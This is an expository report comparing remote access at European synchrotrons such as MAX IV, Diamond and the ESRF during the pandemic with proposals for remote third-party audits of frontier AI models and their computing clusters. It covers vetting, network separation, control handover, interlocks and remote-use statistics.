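# Remote operation of research facilities in the pandemic as a precedent for remote audit of frontier AI models and computing clusters

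## Synchrotrons, AI clusters and the meaning of remote access

Remote access to a research facility means using its instruments over a network instead of travelling to them. When the pandemic closed laboratories and borders in 2020, several of Europe's large X-ray sources came to depend on remote access, with outside scientists mailing in their samples and running the experiments from home. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now face a request that looks similar. Researchers and policymakers want outsiders to examine these systems, and the companies want to be sure that nothing valuable leaks if they agree. If outside scientists could safely run experiments on a national X-ray source from home, can outside evaluators safely examine a leading AI model remotely?

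The synchrotron staff who described their arrangements in 2020 and 2021 were addressing other synchrotron staff and had no reason to think about AI. On the AI side, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers (hired hackers who look for security holes) as outsiders who already handle company secrets under controlled terms. So the comparison has to be built piece by piece, starting with what each kind of host owns and whom it lets in.

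### The X-ray sources and their users

A synchrotron is a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays for studying matter. Magnets bend the path of electrons travelling at close to the speed of light, and at each bend the electrons give off light, which at Diamond ranges from infrared to X-rays, according to Wayforlight's *Diamond Light Source*, a page in a European directory of such facilities. The larger of MAX IV's two rings is 528 metres around (MAX IV, 2026). The beamlines around the ring are experimental stations, each with its own optics, detectors and staff.

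MAX IV, in Lund, is Sweden's national synchrotron laboratory and has taken outside users since 2016. MAX IV (2024) reported 16 beamlines, more than 300 employees and more than 1,700 users a year.

Diamond Light Source, at Harwell in Oxfordshire, is the UK's national synchrotron. Its *Annual Review 2024-2025* (2025) lists 35 beamlines and nine electron microscopes. Its *Annual review 2025-26* (2026) reports 4,837 research users for that year, whose subjects included how roots push through hard soil and the fossil flipper of a Jurassic marine reptile.

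One example of the equipment is BioMAX, a beamline at MAX IV for working out the structure of proteins and other large biological molecules. *Remote experiments at BioMAX* (Gonzalez, 2021) describes how a silicon crystal selects the wavelength and mirrors focus the beam. A robot holds up to 464 frozen samples and can swap one for another in under 25 seconds, and the detector records nearly 100 images a second. Such beamlines typically take five or six years to develop, according to ERF-AISBL's *MAX IV Laboratory*. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, which helps fund those at MAX IV, puts the cost of each at 90 to 150 million Swedish kronor.

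A user is an outside scientist who has won time on one of these instruments, which takes a couple of months. MAX IV calls for proposals twice a year. According to MAX IV's *Standard Access*, beamline staff spend about two weeks checking that each experiment is feasible. Three members of an advisory committee then judge its scientific quality and the applicants' track record, management decides, and a safety team reviews the successful proposals. Diamond Light Source's *Application FAQs* describe a similar process, in which Diamond's own scientists check feasibility, an external panel ranks the proposals and the directors approve the result, usually within twelve weeks of the deadline. Neither facility charges for beamtime won this way, and Diamond aims to give users 80% of the time on each instrument.

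The people who logged in from home were therefore not complete strangers to the facility. Staff had reviewed their plans and earlier publications and knew when they would connect. The users also had a reason to behave well, since most scientists who need a synchrotron will need one again. MAX IV, for example, imposes strict penalties on applicants who failed to file a report on their last experiment. A good deal of the safety in remote sessions may have come from this vetting rather than from the software.

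Companies that do not want to publish can use MAX IV under a non-disclosure agreement and own the results, according to MAX IV (2025). The secrets in that arrangement belong to the visiting company, whereas in an audit of an AI company most of them would belong to the host.

Remote sessions still needed staff on site. At Diamond in June 2020, beamline staff loaded the samples and checked the beamline, a local contact answered the phone, and an accelerator operator sat in the main control room (Smith, 2020, *IT solutions to address operational challenges during COVID-19*). MAX IV has 15 operators and assistant operators for its accelerators. It also employs floor coordinators who, according to MAX IV, are present around the clock to patrol the experimental hall, respond to alarms and help users whose equipment has failed. Some of this work cannot be done remotely. Before a remote user at BioMAX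 can begin, MAX IV's instructions require staff to search the hutch, the shielded room where the X-rays hit the sample, to make sure nobody is inside.

ALBA, a synchrotron near Barcelona, ran without night shifts for part of the pandemic. One night a power supply tripped in the booster, the smaller accelerator that feeds the main ring, and no one noticed. Pont and Fernandez (2021) reported that this left the operator little time to fill the ring and open the beamlines. The harm was small, but a person in the building would probably have caught this kind of fault.

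### What AI developers guard

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models; Brundage and colleagues include those up to a year behind the state of the art. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, many billions of them in the largest models, and they are stored as ordinary files. Anyone who copies these files and knows the model's architecture (how the numbers are combined) can run the model without paying for its training and without the developer's filters and monitoring.

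The comparison with a synchrotron is weakest on theft. An intruder with remote access to MAX IV could waste beamtime, damage equipment or take other people's data, but the facility would still have its storage ring and could recover. At an AI developer, one bad session might be enough for someone to copy a model's weights. That person would then have the model itself, and the developer would have no way of getting it back.

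A training cluster is the set of linked chips, storage and network on which a developer trains a model. Developers guard it because it holds the model's weights during training, along with the data and code used to produce them. Someone who could change what runs on the cluster could also tamper with a model before anyone outside had seen it. The chips are expensive and busy, so even a harmless interruption costs money.

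An outside evaluator is a person or body independent of the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims. Brundage and colleagues want this work to grow into regular auditing, which they define as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with a check of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. They think publication cannot replace auditing, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and outsiders would need expertise to interpret them. They also do not trust companies to check their own work, given how that has gone in other industries.

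Most outside assessments still rest on public information and publicly available products, according to the paper. Developers who grant more access typically do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. No published route exists like the one from proposal to beamtime at MAX IV or Diamond. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practice at first hand and also have an interest in seeing it expand.

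The proposed auditors would interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance documents, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. The more confidence an audit is meant to give, the more access they would have. They should also examine the risk of model theft, but giving them access to check how well the developer protects its weights creates another way for the weights to leak while that access lasts.

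### Remote use, remote operation and remote audit

People use "remote access" for several activities with quite different risks. One is remote use, which means running an experiment or a test on a machine from elsewhere while its owner's staff keep it working. At BioMAX, for example, by Gonzalez's account, users had full control of the experiment from their own computers, but only during their scheduled beamtime, and the remote computer they worked on did not have the beamline control software that staff considered dangerous.

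Remote operation means controlling the machine itself from elsewhere. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble was bringing a new storage ring into service when the pandemic forced it to stop the accelerator in March 2020. Götz (2020), in *ESRF IT Solutions for COVID-19*, recorded that by 13 May the accelerator was running again, with three people in the control room and ten more on Zoom. The operations manager, Laurent Hardy, said that experts at home had diagnosed serious failures, and sometimes even repaired them, more efficiently than on site. Hardy was giving his impression, not a count of faults. Because three people were still in the control room, the case is better evidence for remote expert help than for running an accelerator with nobody there.

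Remote use and remote operation are easy to confuse. The Royal Society of Biology's *Working (a synchrotron) from home* describes researchers as "operating" Diamond from their homes, when in the terms used here they were using it. Diamond's network kept the two separate. Staff at home could read the state of the accelerator's control system, but Smith showed that, while the machine was running, Diamond gave permission to change its settings person by person and task by task. This caution makes sense because a user's mistake usually spoils one experiment, whereas an operator's can cut off the beam to every beamline at once.

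Remote audit means checking an organisation's claims from elsewhere, for the benefit of someone other than that organisation. Brundage and colleagues propose one form, in which automated tools would continuously monitor a model's behaviour using its API, the interface through which other software sends it requests. Auditors would then learn when a change has made an earlier finding out of date. They could do this from anywhere, and it would benefit the customers, insurers and policymakers who rely on the finding. The proposal is part of a long-term plan and does not describe normal practice.

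The synchrotron record mostly covers remote use, which overlaps only partly with remote audit, the main concern for AI. An evaluator who sends ten thousand test questions to a model is running an experiment on a machine that the owner's staff keep working, so BioMAX is a fair comparison for that part of an audit. Remote operation is less relevant because an evaluator seldom needs to control a cluster to check a developer's claims about it. Diamond's distinction between reading the controls and changing them looks more useful for audits.

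Synchrotrons offer no precedent for a host with a stake in the outcome. A crystallographer brings a protein they grew themselves, so they know what is being measured, and the facility has every reason to want an accurate result. In an AI audit, the developer provides the sample, runs the machine it sits on, and may lose money or reputation if the result is bad. The evaluator therefore has to ask whether the model at the other end of the connection is the one the company sells or uses internally.

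Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for audits that can rule out significant deception by the company, and they judge the top two of their four levels not yet feasible. Special hardware, such as secure enclaves, may eventually help. For now, a remote audit has to protect the developer and the evaluator from each other, while synchrotron facilities have experience mainly in protecting the host.

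### The tools

Four tools recur in accounts of remote sessions:

- A VPN, or virtual private network, is an encrypted connection that gives a distant computer a place on an organisation's internal network; MAX IV's *Connect via VPN* offers users a specific connection for each beamline that allows remote work.
- SSH, short for secure shell, is an encrypted login through which a person types commands on a distant machine, often by way of a guarded gateway computer, of which Diamond added a second during the pandemic, as Ferner (2021), in *Diamond Light Source Site Report*, noted.
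- A remote desktop shows the screen of a distant computer and sends back the user's keystrokes and mouse movements, so that the software and data stay where they are unless the owner also allows file transfer.
- Multi-factor authentication means logging in with two or more separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a one-time code from a phone.

MAX IV requires the last of these for outside access to everything except informational pages, because attackers have often already obtained the username and password somewhere else.

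## How much of the facilities' work was done remotely

In the first pandemic year, roughly nine in ten visits to Diamond and the ESRF were remote. The share was about half at Diamond just before the pandemic and at the ESRF in 2021, and far below half at most European facilities before the pandemic. These figures describe remote use by visiting scientists. At Diamond and the ESRF, operators went on running the accelerators from the control room. It is therefore misleading to say, as people sometimes do, that large research facilities ran up to half of their operation remotely during the pandemic.

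### What the percentages count

Some facilities count projects, some count sessions and some count people. A project is an approved proposal, which may receive several blocks of beamtime, and each block is a session. A visit usually means one person taking part in one session, so a session with one scientist at the beamline and four at home adds one on-site visit and four remote ones. A unique user appears once in the year's total, however many sessions they joined.

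The idea that half the work was remote may come partly from Diamond. *Research infrastructures scramble to provide remote access during the pandemic* (Science|Business, May 2020) reported that Diamond was already offering remote access to about 45% of projects. This is the share of projects offered remote access, not the share of work done remotely, and it reflects what Diamond had built before the pandemic.

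Diamond has the longest run of figures for visits. Its *Key Facts and Figures* for 2018/19 and its annual reviews for 2019/20, 2020/21, 2021/22, 2022/23 and 2024/25 give separate figures for on-site and remote visits by academic users. The reporting years run from April to March. A New Year message (Diamond Light Source, 2026) adds figures for the calendar year 2025.

| Period | On-site visits | Remote visits | Remote share |
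|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 6,332 | 4,459 | 41% |
| 2019/20 | 6,454 | 5,851 | 48% |
| 2020/21 | 488 | 4,473 | 90% |
| 2021/22 | 2,460 | 4,253 | 63% |
| 2022/23 | 5,279 | 3,914 | 43% |
| 2024/25 | 6,596 | 4,617 | 41% |
| Calendar 2025 | 6,028 | 5,254 | 47% |

The message about 2025 refers to "users", but these are probably visits too, because the total is more than twice the number of research users that Diamond Light Source reported for 2025/26.

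In the first pandemic year, the remote share of visits nearly doubled, but the number of remote visits fell by almost a quarter because Diamond was doing less. It cut its operating week to four days and delivered 3,445 hours of beam to users instead of the scheduled 5,088. The number of shifts it awarded fell by 42%, from 13,462 to 7,759. Ferner recorded that in spring 2020 Diamond had cancelled every experiment unrelated to the pandemic. Remote visits fell less than shifts did, but they did not replace the on-site visits, most of which never took place.

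The remote share of user visits at the ESRF also peaked and then dropped. McCarthy reported in *Highlights 2020* that nearly 90% of user visits in 2020 were remote, meaning that the user took part without travelling to Grenoble. *Highlights 2021* reported that 46% of visits by public users in 2021 were remote, and that 48% of public sessions had no users on site.

The 90% figure for 2020 covers only the period from 25 August, when the ESRF reopened its X-ray beamlines to users after a 20-month upgrade. Nearly all user experiments after the restart were remote, according to ESRF's *User Operation Facts and Figures*. But according to ESRF's *Highlights 2020*, the facility had also rewritten its guidelines for allocating beamtime so that researchers could conduct or follow most of the experiments from elsewhere. The 90% therefore partly reflects which experiments the ESRF chose.

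At MAX IV the change was sharpest at BioMAX, the protein beamline. Nan (2020), in *MXCuBE at MAX IV*, wrote that remote sessions began there in October 2019 and were the only kind from mid-March 2020. Across the whole facility, 14.7% of 1,732 unique users were remote in 2023, according to MAX IV's *Annual Report 2023*. BioMAX was still working mainly in fully remote mode that year, and other beamlines offered remote access to varying extents. The 14.7% comes from after the travel restrictions, so it does not show how much of MAX IV's work was remote in 2020 or 2021. It also counts each person once, so it is not directly comparable with Diamond's figure, which is a share of visits.

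Remote use varied widely at other synchrotrons. SOLEIL's *Looking back on 2020* reports more than 500 remote experiments at the French national synchrotron that year, up from 193 in 2019. At PETRA III in Hamburg, the Swedish X-ray centre CeXS counted 42 Swedish projects in 2020. One used remote access and nine sent samples by mail, while 102 Swedish users still made the trip. CeXS listed mailed samples separately from remote access, but other counts combine the two, which can make remote access look much more common.

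### The two surveys of 2020

The Association of European-Level Research Infrastructure Facilities (ERF) surveyed research facilities twice in 2020. In spring, it sent a questionnaire about working practices to facilities in Europe that were open to international users (ERF, 2020). It received 27 replies by 21 April and 28 in total, according to later accounts. Only a third of the facilities had stayed even partly open when the pandemic broke out. By the end of April, about ten were serving outside users, nearly all of them with special services for COVID-19 research.

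The autumn survey closed on 30 October, just before the second wave. Kolar, Harrison and Gliksohn published the results in *Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Working Practices of Analytical Facilities* (2021). The survey received 27 replies, mainly from synchrotrons, neutron sources and laser laboratories. The respondents included Diamond, SOLEIL and DESY (which runs PETRA III), but not MAX IV or the ESRF.

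By then 20 of the 27 facilities were fully operational, although most served fewer outside users than before. Three offered only remote access, with samples arriving by post, and one had as many users on site as before the pandemic. The others that were serving users combined remote and on-site access.

More than 90% of respondents said that remote access made up no more than 20% of all access before the pandemic. In October, 30% estimated that it made up more than 60%. 70% expected it to stay above its pre-pandemic level in the medium to long term.

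These figures are the facilities' own estimates in broad bands, and a small laser laboratory counts as much as Diamond. Harrison was Diamond's chief executive at the time, so the survey also came from within the field. Still, the differences are large enough that the general picture is probably right. Remote access was marginal at most of these facilities in 2019 and dominant at about eight of them by October 2020. Diamond was unusual because nearly half of its visits were remote before the first lockdown, and taking it as typical would overestimate how ready the others were.

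### Why crystallography was ready

Diamond's high starting point came largely from one technique, macromolecular crystallography, which determines the structure of proteins by firing X-rays at protein crystals. Smith showed that in 2015 about 50% of this work at Diamond was fully remote, 20% was mixed and 30% was on site. In 2018, 70% of visits to two of the crystallography beamlines were fully remote. In 2019, the figure was 75–80% of sessions on four beamlines, but that includes automated sessions, which nobody needs to control, even remotely.

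Some of Diamond's heaviest remote users were in Oxford and London, within easy reach by car or train. They presumably worked remotely because going in person added little.

It added little because protein crystals reach the beamline in a standard form. They are frozen and mounted on pins, which are held in round containers called pucks, 16 to a puck, and a robot lifts them into the beam one by one. In Times Higher Education's *Covid triggers remote-experiment revolution at labs across Europe* (2021), Harrison called this "a pipeline", in which scientists ship hundreds of samples and a robot works through them. Nan reported that remote users at BioMAX got through about one puck an hour. *Status and perspective of protein crystallography* (2025), a paper on MAX IV's protein beamlines, attributes both remote and fully automated data collection to advances in standardisation, instrumentation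 and computing. It also says that both require an extremely reliable beamline whose hardware and software work together seamlessly.

The standard form also let facilities serve people they had never met. DESY reported successful sessions at P11, a crystallography beamline at PETRA III, with users who had never been on site. It also reported shipments to countries as far away as China and India.

When Diamond planned to accept mailed samples for other techniques in 2020, Smith said the main challenge was its sample database, which could describe only crystallography samples. Diamond had to agree on what information should come with the new samples before a robot or a remote user could work with them.

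A fixed set of test questions is probably the part of an AI evaluation that most resembles this. The questions come in a standard format, software can send them, and the evaluator gains little by being in the building. If the synchrotron experience carries over, developers should be able to offer this kind of test remotely first, and remote evaluation will become difficult when evaluators want to do something that nobody has standardised.

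### What still needed people on site

Facility managers told Science|Business in May 2020 that three kinds of work were hard to do remotely: simulations of new manufacturing processes, bespoke measurements that need their own equipment, and big experiments with large teams from companies and universities. Some beamlines also needed more than two people to run. Kolar and colleagues concluded in the autumn that complex experiments could not be done remotely in the short term, and recommended getting the users who run them back on site as soon as possible. Harrison told Times Higher Education that it was still a "grey area" whether experiments needing thought and creativity could be run remotely.

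The difference showed up within single facilities. One synchrotron explained in the autumn survey that some of its "medium" ratings were averages, because the problems were small for crystallography and large for work such as engineering experiments. In an engineering experiment, a team may bring its own rig and adjust it as the results come in, and a robot built to pick up pins can't help with that.

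Even at BioMAX, Gonzalez noted, full remote sessions were available only for frozen samples loaded by the robot. MAX IV requires someone from the team on site for hazardous samples and for experiments with special instruments or set-ups, though colleagues can join remotely.

Small physical faults also disrupted routine sessions. Nan listed two frequent ones at BioMAX, where the robot tried to mount a sample from an empty position or the sample holder's pin was too long. A newer fault was a holder frozen to the base of its puck. A person standing next to the robot might fix any of these in minutes. For remote users, MAX IV turned some common recovery steps into commands in the control software. It also modified the robot's gripper to accept a slightly wider range of pin lengths, which made the robot more reliable, according to the 2025 paper. Someone still has to repair broken parts, and DESY's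 account of 2020 at P11 includes repairs to the gripper there.

Smith wrote that Diamond's existing remote tools had generally worked well for the instruments still running, but that callouts and troubleshooting were harder for staff to handle off site. Engineers who wrote data-analysis software could manage from home, but those who wrote control software had a harder time because they needed hardware in the laboratory.

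It was also hard for remote users to tell whether an experiment was going well. *Large Data Acquisition and Analytics at Synchrotron Radiation Facilities* (Panta, Scorzelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at CHESS, a synchrotron in Ithaca, New York. Remote users could log in to the beamline computers, but they had no good way to spot corrupted files or check in real time that a dataset was complete. They also needed to know CHESS's systems well, which often delayed troubleshooting while beamtime ran out. Panta and colleagues built web dashboards to fix this and tested them with 43 research groups. The evidence that the dashboards helped is informal feedback from staff and users, which is clearer evidence that people wanted them than of how much beamtime they saved.

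Harrison told Times Higher Education that someone who is there for the whole experiment picks up "little nuances" that do not appear on a screen. This seems relevant to an AI audit, where an evaluator may learn something from an engineer's hesitation or an offhand remark about a failed test. It is hard to say how much is lost by not being there, and none of the facilities measured it.

### The cost to staff

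Remote access saved users a journey but gave facility staff more work, because they had to unpack and load the samples, watch the equipment and explain over a video call what the user would otherwise have seen. In the autumn survey, facilities named the workload of instrument scientists as one of the main difficulties, along with fewer chances to train users and the complexity of some experiments.

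More than eight in ten facilities reported overworked instrument scientists, according to Times Higher Education. The facilities rated the problem as low, medium or high, so that figure may include some that rated it low. But Kolar spoke of "immense pressure", and Harrison said that facilities needed safeguards to stop staff from working around the clock.

No facility in the survey reported receiving extra outside money for remote access. Those that paid for it moved funds from elsewhere in their own budgets, and one also redirected some of its European Commission funding. Kolar and colleagues concluded that facilities would need more staff to return to their earlier levels of use if so much of the access stayed remote. Their report also asks funders for support, so they had an interest in reaching that conclusion. But the reasoning is sound, because a facility whose own staff do the work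 of visiting teams needs more staff or has to run fewer experiments.

In return for the extra work, facilities expected more experiments in the same time, less travel, and room for more people to follow each experiment. Kolar also pointed to the benefits for scientists who could not have afforded the trip and for those with mobility problems. Participants in a US Department of Energy roundtable on user facilities acknowledged that the balance of costs and benefits would differ between facilities.

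The lesson about staffing is probably the more useful one for AI developers. A developer that offers remote sessions to outside evaluators should expect to staff those sessions, and an evaluator should ask who the staff will be and how many hours they have available.

### What remained after the restrictions

The available yearly figures don't clearly support the 70% of facilities that expected a lasting rise. Diamond's remote share was 41% in 2024/25, the same as in 2018/19, and the 47% for 2025 is close to the level just before the pandemic. The mix of experiments behind those totals may have changed.

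The remote share of public visits to the ESRF fell to 25% in 2022 and 24% in 2023, according to its *Highlights 2022* and *Highlights 2023*. The ESRF noted that most users still preferred to come in person. In 2023, 27% of public sessions were fully remote, and 97.5% of those were for crystallography. Fully remote sessions in other fields therefore made up less than 1% of public sessions that year, when users could travel again, even though the ESRF had set up mail-in and remote access on every beamline in 2020.

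Partly remote work spread further than fully remote work. Another 9% of the ESRF's public sessions in 2023 were hybrid, with the essential people at the beamline and the rest of the team online. ESRF News (2024) reports that more than 450 of some 1,100 experiments over half a year involved some remote access, a broader category that could include a single colleague following from home. Facilities that had done little remote work before the pandemic probably kept more of the change than Diamond did. Most CHESS users, for example, travelled to Ithaca for their beamtime before 2020, and CHESS still uses the remote tools it introduced in the pandemic.

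In crystallography, the next step has been to run experiments without a remote user. MAX IV's *New report* on industrial use describes AutoMAX, an unattended service at the BioMAX beamline that had trial runs in 2024. Users mail in their crystals with a measurement plan, and the beamline collects the data within a week without anyone outside the facility having to log in.

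## How a remote session at MAX IV or Diamond works

After MAX IV approves a proposal for a remote experiment at BioMAX, beamline staff agree on dates with the team. The team then registers a session in DUO, MAX IV's online system for users, and enters the shifts, the number of participants and the samples. MAX IV asks for two weeks' notice of hazardous samples and three days' notice of others. The form serves security as well as safety, because a team that hasn't registered its session can't get remote access to the beamline.

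The team then lists its samples in a database and ships them in a dewar, an insulated flask that keeps them frozen. Each sample must measure 22 mm from the base of its holder to the tip, because a longer one can make the robot collide with the diffractometer, the device that holds and turns the crystal in the beam. New and infrequent users must arrange training with staff beforehand. NSLS-II, a synchrotron on Long Island, is stricter. According to *AMX*, a paper on one of its protein beamlines, users qualify for remote access only after at least two in-person visits, so that they have met the staff and tried most of the functions.

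On the day, staff prepare the beamline and load the samples between eight and nine in the morning. Once they have searched the hutch, they tell the users that they can start and whom to contact if they have trouble. For a morning experiment, users log in at nine.

### Logging in to BioMAX

The basic design has changed little since Gonzalez described it in March 2021, although MAX IV has replaced its VPN software and stopped sending login codes by text message. Remote users connect to two networks. The "white" network gives access to computers for processing data, and members of an active proposal can use it at any time. The "blue" network gives access to the beamline. Users automatically get permission to enter it when their beamtime starts, and they have to set up the connection again for every visit.

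The time limit keeps previous users out of the current experiment. It also makes a stolen password less useful, since the thief can reach the beamline only during the owner's beamtime. The thief could still try the white network, where the owner's data are.

This limit depends on an accurate list of people. MAX IV's troubleshooting notes suggest that someone named in an earlier session of the same proposal also qualifies, so a person who has left the team may keep access until somebody notices. A newly added user can wait up to half an hour for permission to take effect. If removing a name takes as long, staff need a faster way to remove the person, which the control software provides.

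Users log in with a password and a one-time code, and the VPN software saves the login for 12 hours. This is convenient during a long experiment, but someone else using a user's unlocked laptop may not have to enter a new code.

When the beamtime ends, users lose remote access to the beamline but keep access to the processing cluster, where they can continue analysing the data.

### What a BioMAX user can touch

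Once connected, the user sees the desktop of a virtual server that MAX IV reserves for remote sessions. It looks like the workstations at the beamline. If the user's internet connection drops, the software keeps running and any measurement in progress continues, so the crystal isn't ruined halfway through. The user can reconnect later, even from another place.

The server lacks the more dangerous control software, so users work through MXCuBE, a program for running crystallography experiments. It lets them mount samples, centre a crystal in the beam and collect images, but shows the detailed controls for the sample robot only to staff.

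This caution is needed because several moving parts share a small space around the sample. Nan (2015) described a collision at MAX-lab, MAX IV's predecessor. MXCuBE had started a new measurement and raised the beamstop, a small piece of metal that catches the direct beam. The robot then brought in another sample without checking the state of the diffractometer, and its gripper hit the beamstop's arm. Keeping users away from the motors would not have prevented this accident, because it happened when the programs were not coordinated.

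A BioMAX user can still damage something. MAX IV tells remote users to call staff if a sample is sitting at an odd angle, because ordering the robot to remove it would cause a collision. This instruction prevents damage only if the user has read it and looks at the video.

From the server, users can reach only the cluster that processes images during the experiment. This keeps a mistake, or an intruder using someone's account, from affecting other beamlines. The user's computer can also have only one VPN connection open at a time, so it can't connect to the blue and white networks at once.

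Another reason to separate the machines is that users' programs can interfere with the controls. In *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns*, a program chose each measurement based on the results of earlier ones. The researchers ran it on a separate computing node because software installed for one experiment might disrupt the beamline for the next team. But the program still had to send instructions to the beamline, so the separation couldn't be complete.

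The Shanghai synchrotron gives remote users less to work with. According to *The Big Data Science Center at the Shanghai Synchrotron Radiation Facility*, they get only the applications they strictly need and no remote desktop. This is probably safer, because a desktop gives an intruder many more things to try, but users also have fewer options when something unexpected happens.

BioMAX users transfer their data home over the internet. MAX IV does not let them copy it to external disks, because a disk could bring malware into the facility. The rule is not meant to stop data from leaving, since users come to collect it.

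### Who has control

Several members of a team can log in to MXCuBE at once, but only one, the "master", can give commands. This prevents two people in different cities from sending the robot conflicting commands. The master is normally whoever logged in first. The others are observers, who can follow what the master does, watch the video and use the chat.

An observer can ask for control, and the master can hand it over. If the master doesn't respond, MXCuBE by default transfers control after a waiting period. This keeps a session from getting stuck when the master is away, but it also lets an observer take over without anyone's agreement. According to the Australian Synchrotron's *Remote Access*, the person in control there can approve each request or let the system approve requests automatically.

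MXCuBE rejects anyone who doesn't belong to the proposal, even if they have a valid MAX IV account. This prevents other research groups from watching and provides a second check if the VPN has let in the wrong person. Everyone in the session can see who else is logged in. Only staff can log someone out or take control without asking, which they may need to do when a user is making a mistake and not answering the phone.

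At the ESRF, remote users can log in only if they have a scheduled experiment and the session at the beamline has authorised their login. They join as observers, and staff then hand over control. This takes more staff time than the automatic permission at BioMAX, but it means someone at the facility knows that the remote user has arrived.

### How Diamond separates users from the accelerator

At Diamond, crystallography users connect by remote desktop to the beamline's control computers on the day of their experiment. Diamond Light Source's *Remote Access* explains that only people registered for the visit can log in to those computers. Someone who picks the wrong beamline may end up on an ordinary PC that can't start an experiment. After three failed login attempts, Diamond blocks the user's internet address for 15 minutes, which also locks out any colleagues who share it.

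These rules sometimes keep out legitimate users. Diamond warns that if a team discovers at night that it forgot to register a member, the facility probably can't fix the problem and will have to reschedule the visit.

The accelerator is on a separate network, which visiting scientists do not need to enter. Smith showed that Diamond's own staff, when working from home, had a read-only view of it from the office and development networks. Diamond permitted changes for one person and one task at a time, and these went through another guarded gateway. Authorised staff could use that gateway more freely when the accelerator was shut down.

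An engineer at home could therefore diagnose a fault without being able to cause another. If the repair required a change, someone had to authorize that engineer to make it, and the operator in the control room could respond if it went wrong.

The idea of giving one control room authority over everyone else is older than the pandemic. In *Status Report of the Inter-Laboratory Task Force on Remote Operation*, Czarapata, Hartill and colleagues (2001) considered how laboratories on different continents might share the running of one accelerator. They found no technical obstacle to operating it remotely. Only one control room would be in charge at a time, and its operators would grant permissions to the others. The fastest protective functions and the radiation-safety staff would stay at the accelerator. They expected management and communication to be the harder problems.

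Diamond's login procedure for visitors was weaker than its protection of the accelerator. Diamond had planned since 2020 to require multi-factor authentication for all remote access. In October 2023, *MFA for SSH at Diamond Light Source* (Thorne, 2023) reported that the staff VPNs had it but Diamond was still working on it for SSH and the remote desktop, which visiting scientists also used.

The delay arose because Diamond's existing system worked only for people with staff accounts. An alternative would also work for visitors, but they would have to enrol themselves and answer some questions that required IT knowledge. Thorne also noted that many staff and users disliked the idea. The plan was to trust the password alone at a person's first login and then ask them to enrol. A thief who already had the password could therefore log in first and enrol their own phone.

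Other facilities have managed to enrol visitors. MAX IV and the Australian Synchrotron require one-time codes, and the Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin (HZB), which runs the BESSY II synchrotron, requires multi-factor authentication for remote users. According to *The macromolecular crystallography beamlines of the Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin at the BESSY II*, HZB also has technical staff on call at all hours.

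### Live control and queued requests

Remote users have a lot of control over Diamond's electron microscopes. They connect to a support computer and from there to the microscope's own controls. Smith said in 2020 that staff monitored these connections.

Diamond Light Source's *Remote access to eBIC systems for data collection, analysis, session monitoring* (2026) sets out the current limits. Users see only the support computer for the microscope they have booked, and only during their session. Only one person can connect at a time, and anyone else needs that person's approval. Three wrong passwords lock the account until Diamond's IT staff unlock it.

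A user who leaves without disconnecting can therefore shut out the next user. The local contact, the staff member assigned to the session, then has to close the old connection by hand. Local contacts take calls during working hours, and coordinators in the experimental hall take them at other times. So a microscope expert probably doesn't watch every action overnight, even though sessions are described as "monitored by staff".

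VMXi, one of Diamond's protein beamlines, works very differently. Sanchez-Weatherby, Sandy and colleagues (2019) explain in *VMXi* that users have no scheduled beamtime and never operate the beamline directly. They leave plates of growing crystals in storage units beside the beamline, which photograph the crystals automatically. Users view the pictures on a website, mark the crystals worth measuring and submit a request. For each request in the queue, software has robots fetch the plate, collects the data and notifies the user when the results are ready.

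Diamond offers a similar service for frozen crystals. Users choose from a few standard recipes, such as one for checking whether a small molecule has attached to a protein. They can post their samples only after Diamond's safety staff approve them, according to Diamond Light Source's *MX Responsive Beamtime Guide*. The service had measured well over 100,000 samples by March 2023, according to Diamond's *Unattended Data Collection (UDC) User Training* (2023).

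A queue is safer than a live session because the user only fills in a form. Someone with a stolen account might waste beamtime or read the results, but could not operate the motors. The facility can also check a request before carrying it out, whereas a live command takes effect immediately.

During unattended collection, the user can't react to what happens. Diamond advises against it for split crystals and for projects where someone has to choose the best part of a crystal. Diamond can, however, move samples to an ordinary remote session after the automatic run. It seems sensible to process the samples that fit a recipe automatically first, then leave the rest to people with live access.

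### Interlocks

The limits on accounts and software protect the equipment and the data. Synchrotrons rely on interlocks to protect people from radiation by keeping the beam out of a hutch unless certain physical conditions hold. Wilson's *Review of Personnel Safety Systems at DLS* describes how they work at Diamond.

A trained person has to search the hutch before the beam can enter. They identify themselves with a card and walk a fixed route, pressing buttons in order. The last button is outside, and they can press it only after closing the area. The heavy door has two electric locks and a separate magnetic switch that detects whether it is closed.

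Shutters between the hutch and the accelerator block the beam when people need to go in. If a shutter fails to close, the system closes another one further upstream. If someone opens a door and the required shutter is not closed, the system dumps the electron beam, because a shutter takes about two seconds to move. This interrupts every beamline, but it is the quickest way to stop the exposure.

Two parallel chains of relays, which are electrically operated switches, make the decisions. Engineers set the logic by wiring the relays together. The control system can monitor the relays, but only someone with physical access can rewire them. A remote user who asks for the beam while the door is open should therefore not get it, whether careless, malicious or an impostor. This protection is stronger than any account or password rule at either facility.

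Wilson acknowledges that the search is the weak point because it depends on a person. Rosborg (2025), in *Radiation safety risk matrices at MAX IV and other synchrotron light sources*, gives MAX IV's assessment of what could happen if someone were still in the hutch after the search. Without safeguards, MAX IV would expect this to happen repeatedly over the facility's life, with a possible dose of more than one sievert, enough to cause radiation sickness. It rates the likelihood as effectively zero with its safeguards, which include time limits on the search, a warning period before the shutters can open, and emergency stops inside and outside the hutch. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured accident rates.

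MAX IV uses safety-rated programmable controllers instead of Diamond's wired relays. *The MAX IV personnel safety system*, an older presentation by Rosborg, shows that these controllers communicate with their sensors and switches over Ethernet. Their independence from remote users therefore depends on who can reach that network and change the controllers' programs. According to the same presentation, someone able to recognise and correct radiation-safety problems had to be on site whenever the facility was running. If nobody was there, staff had to remove the control-room keys that enable the radiation sources.

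### What facilities did in 2024

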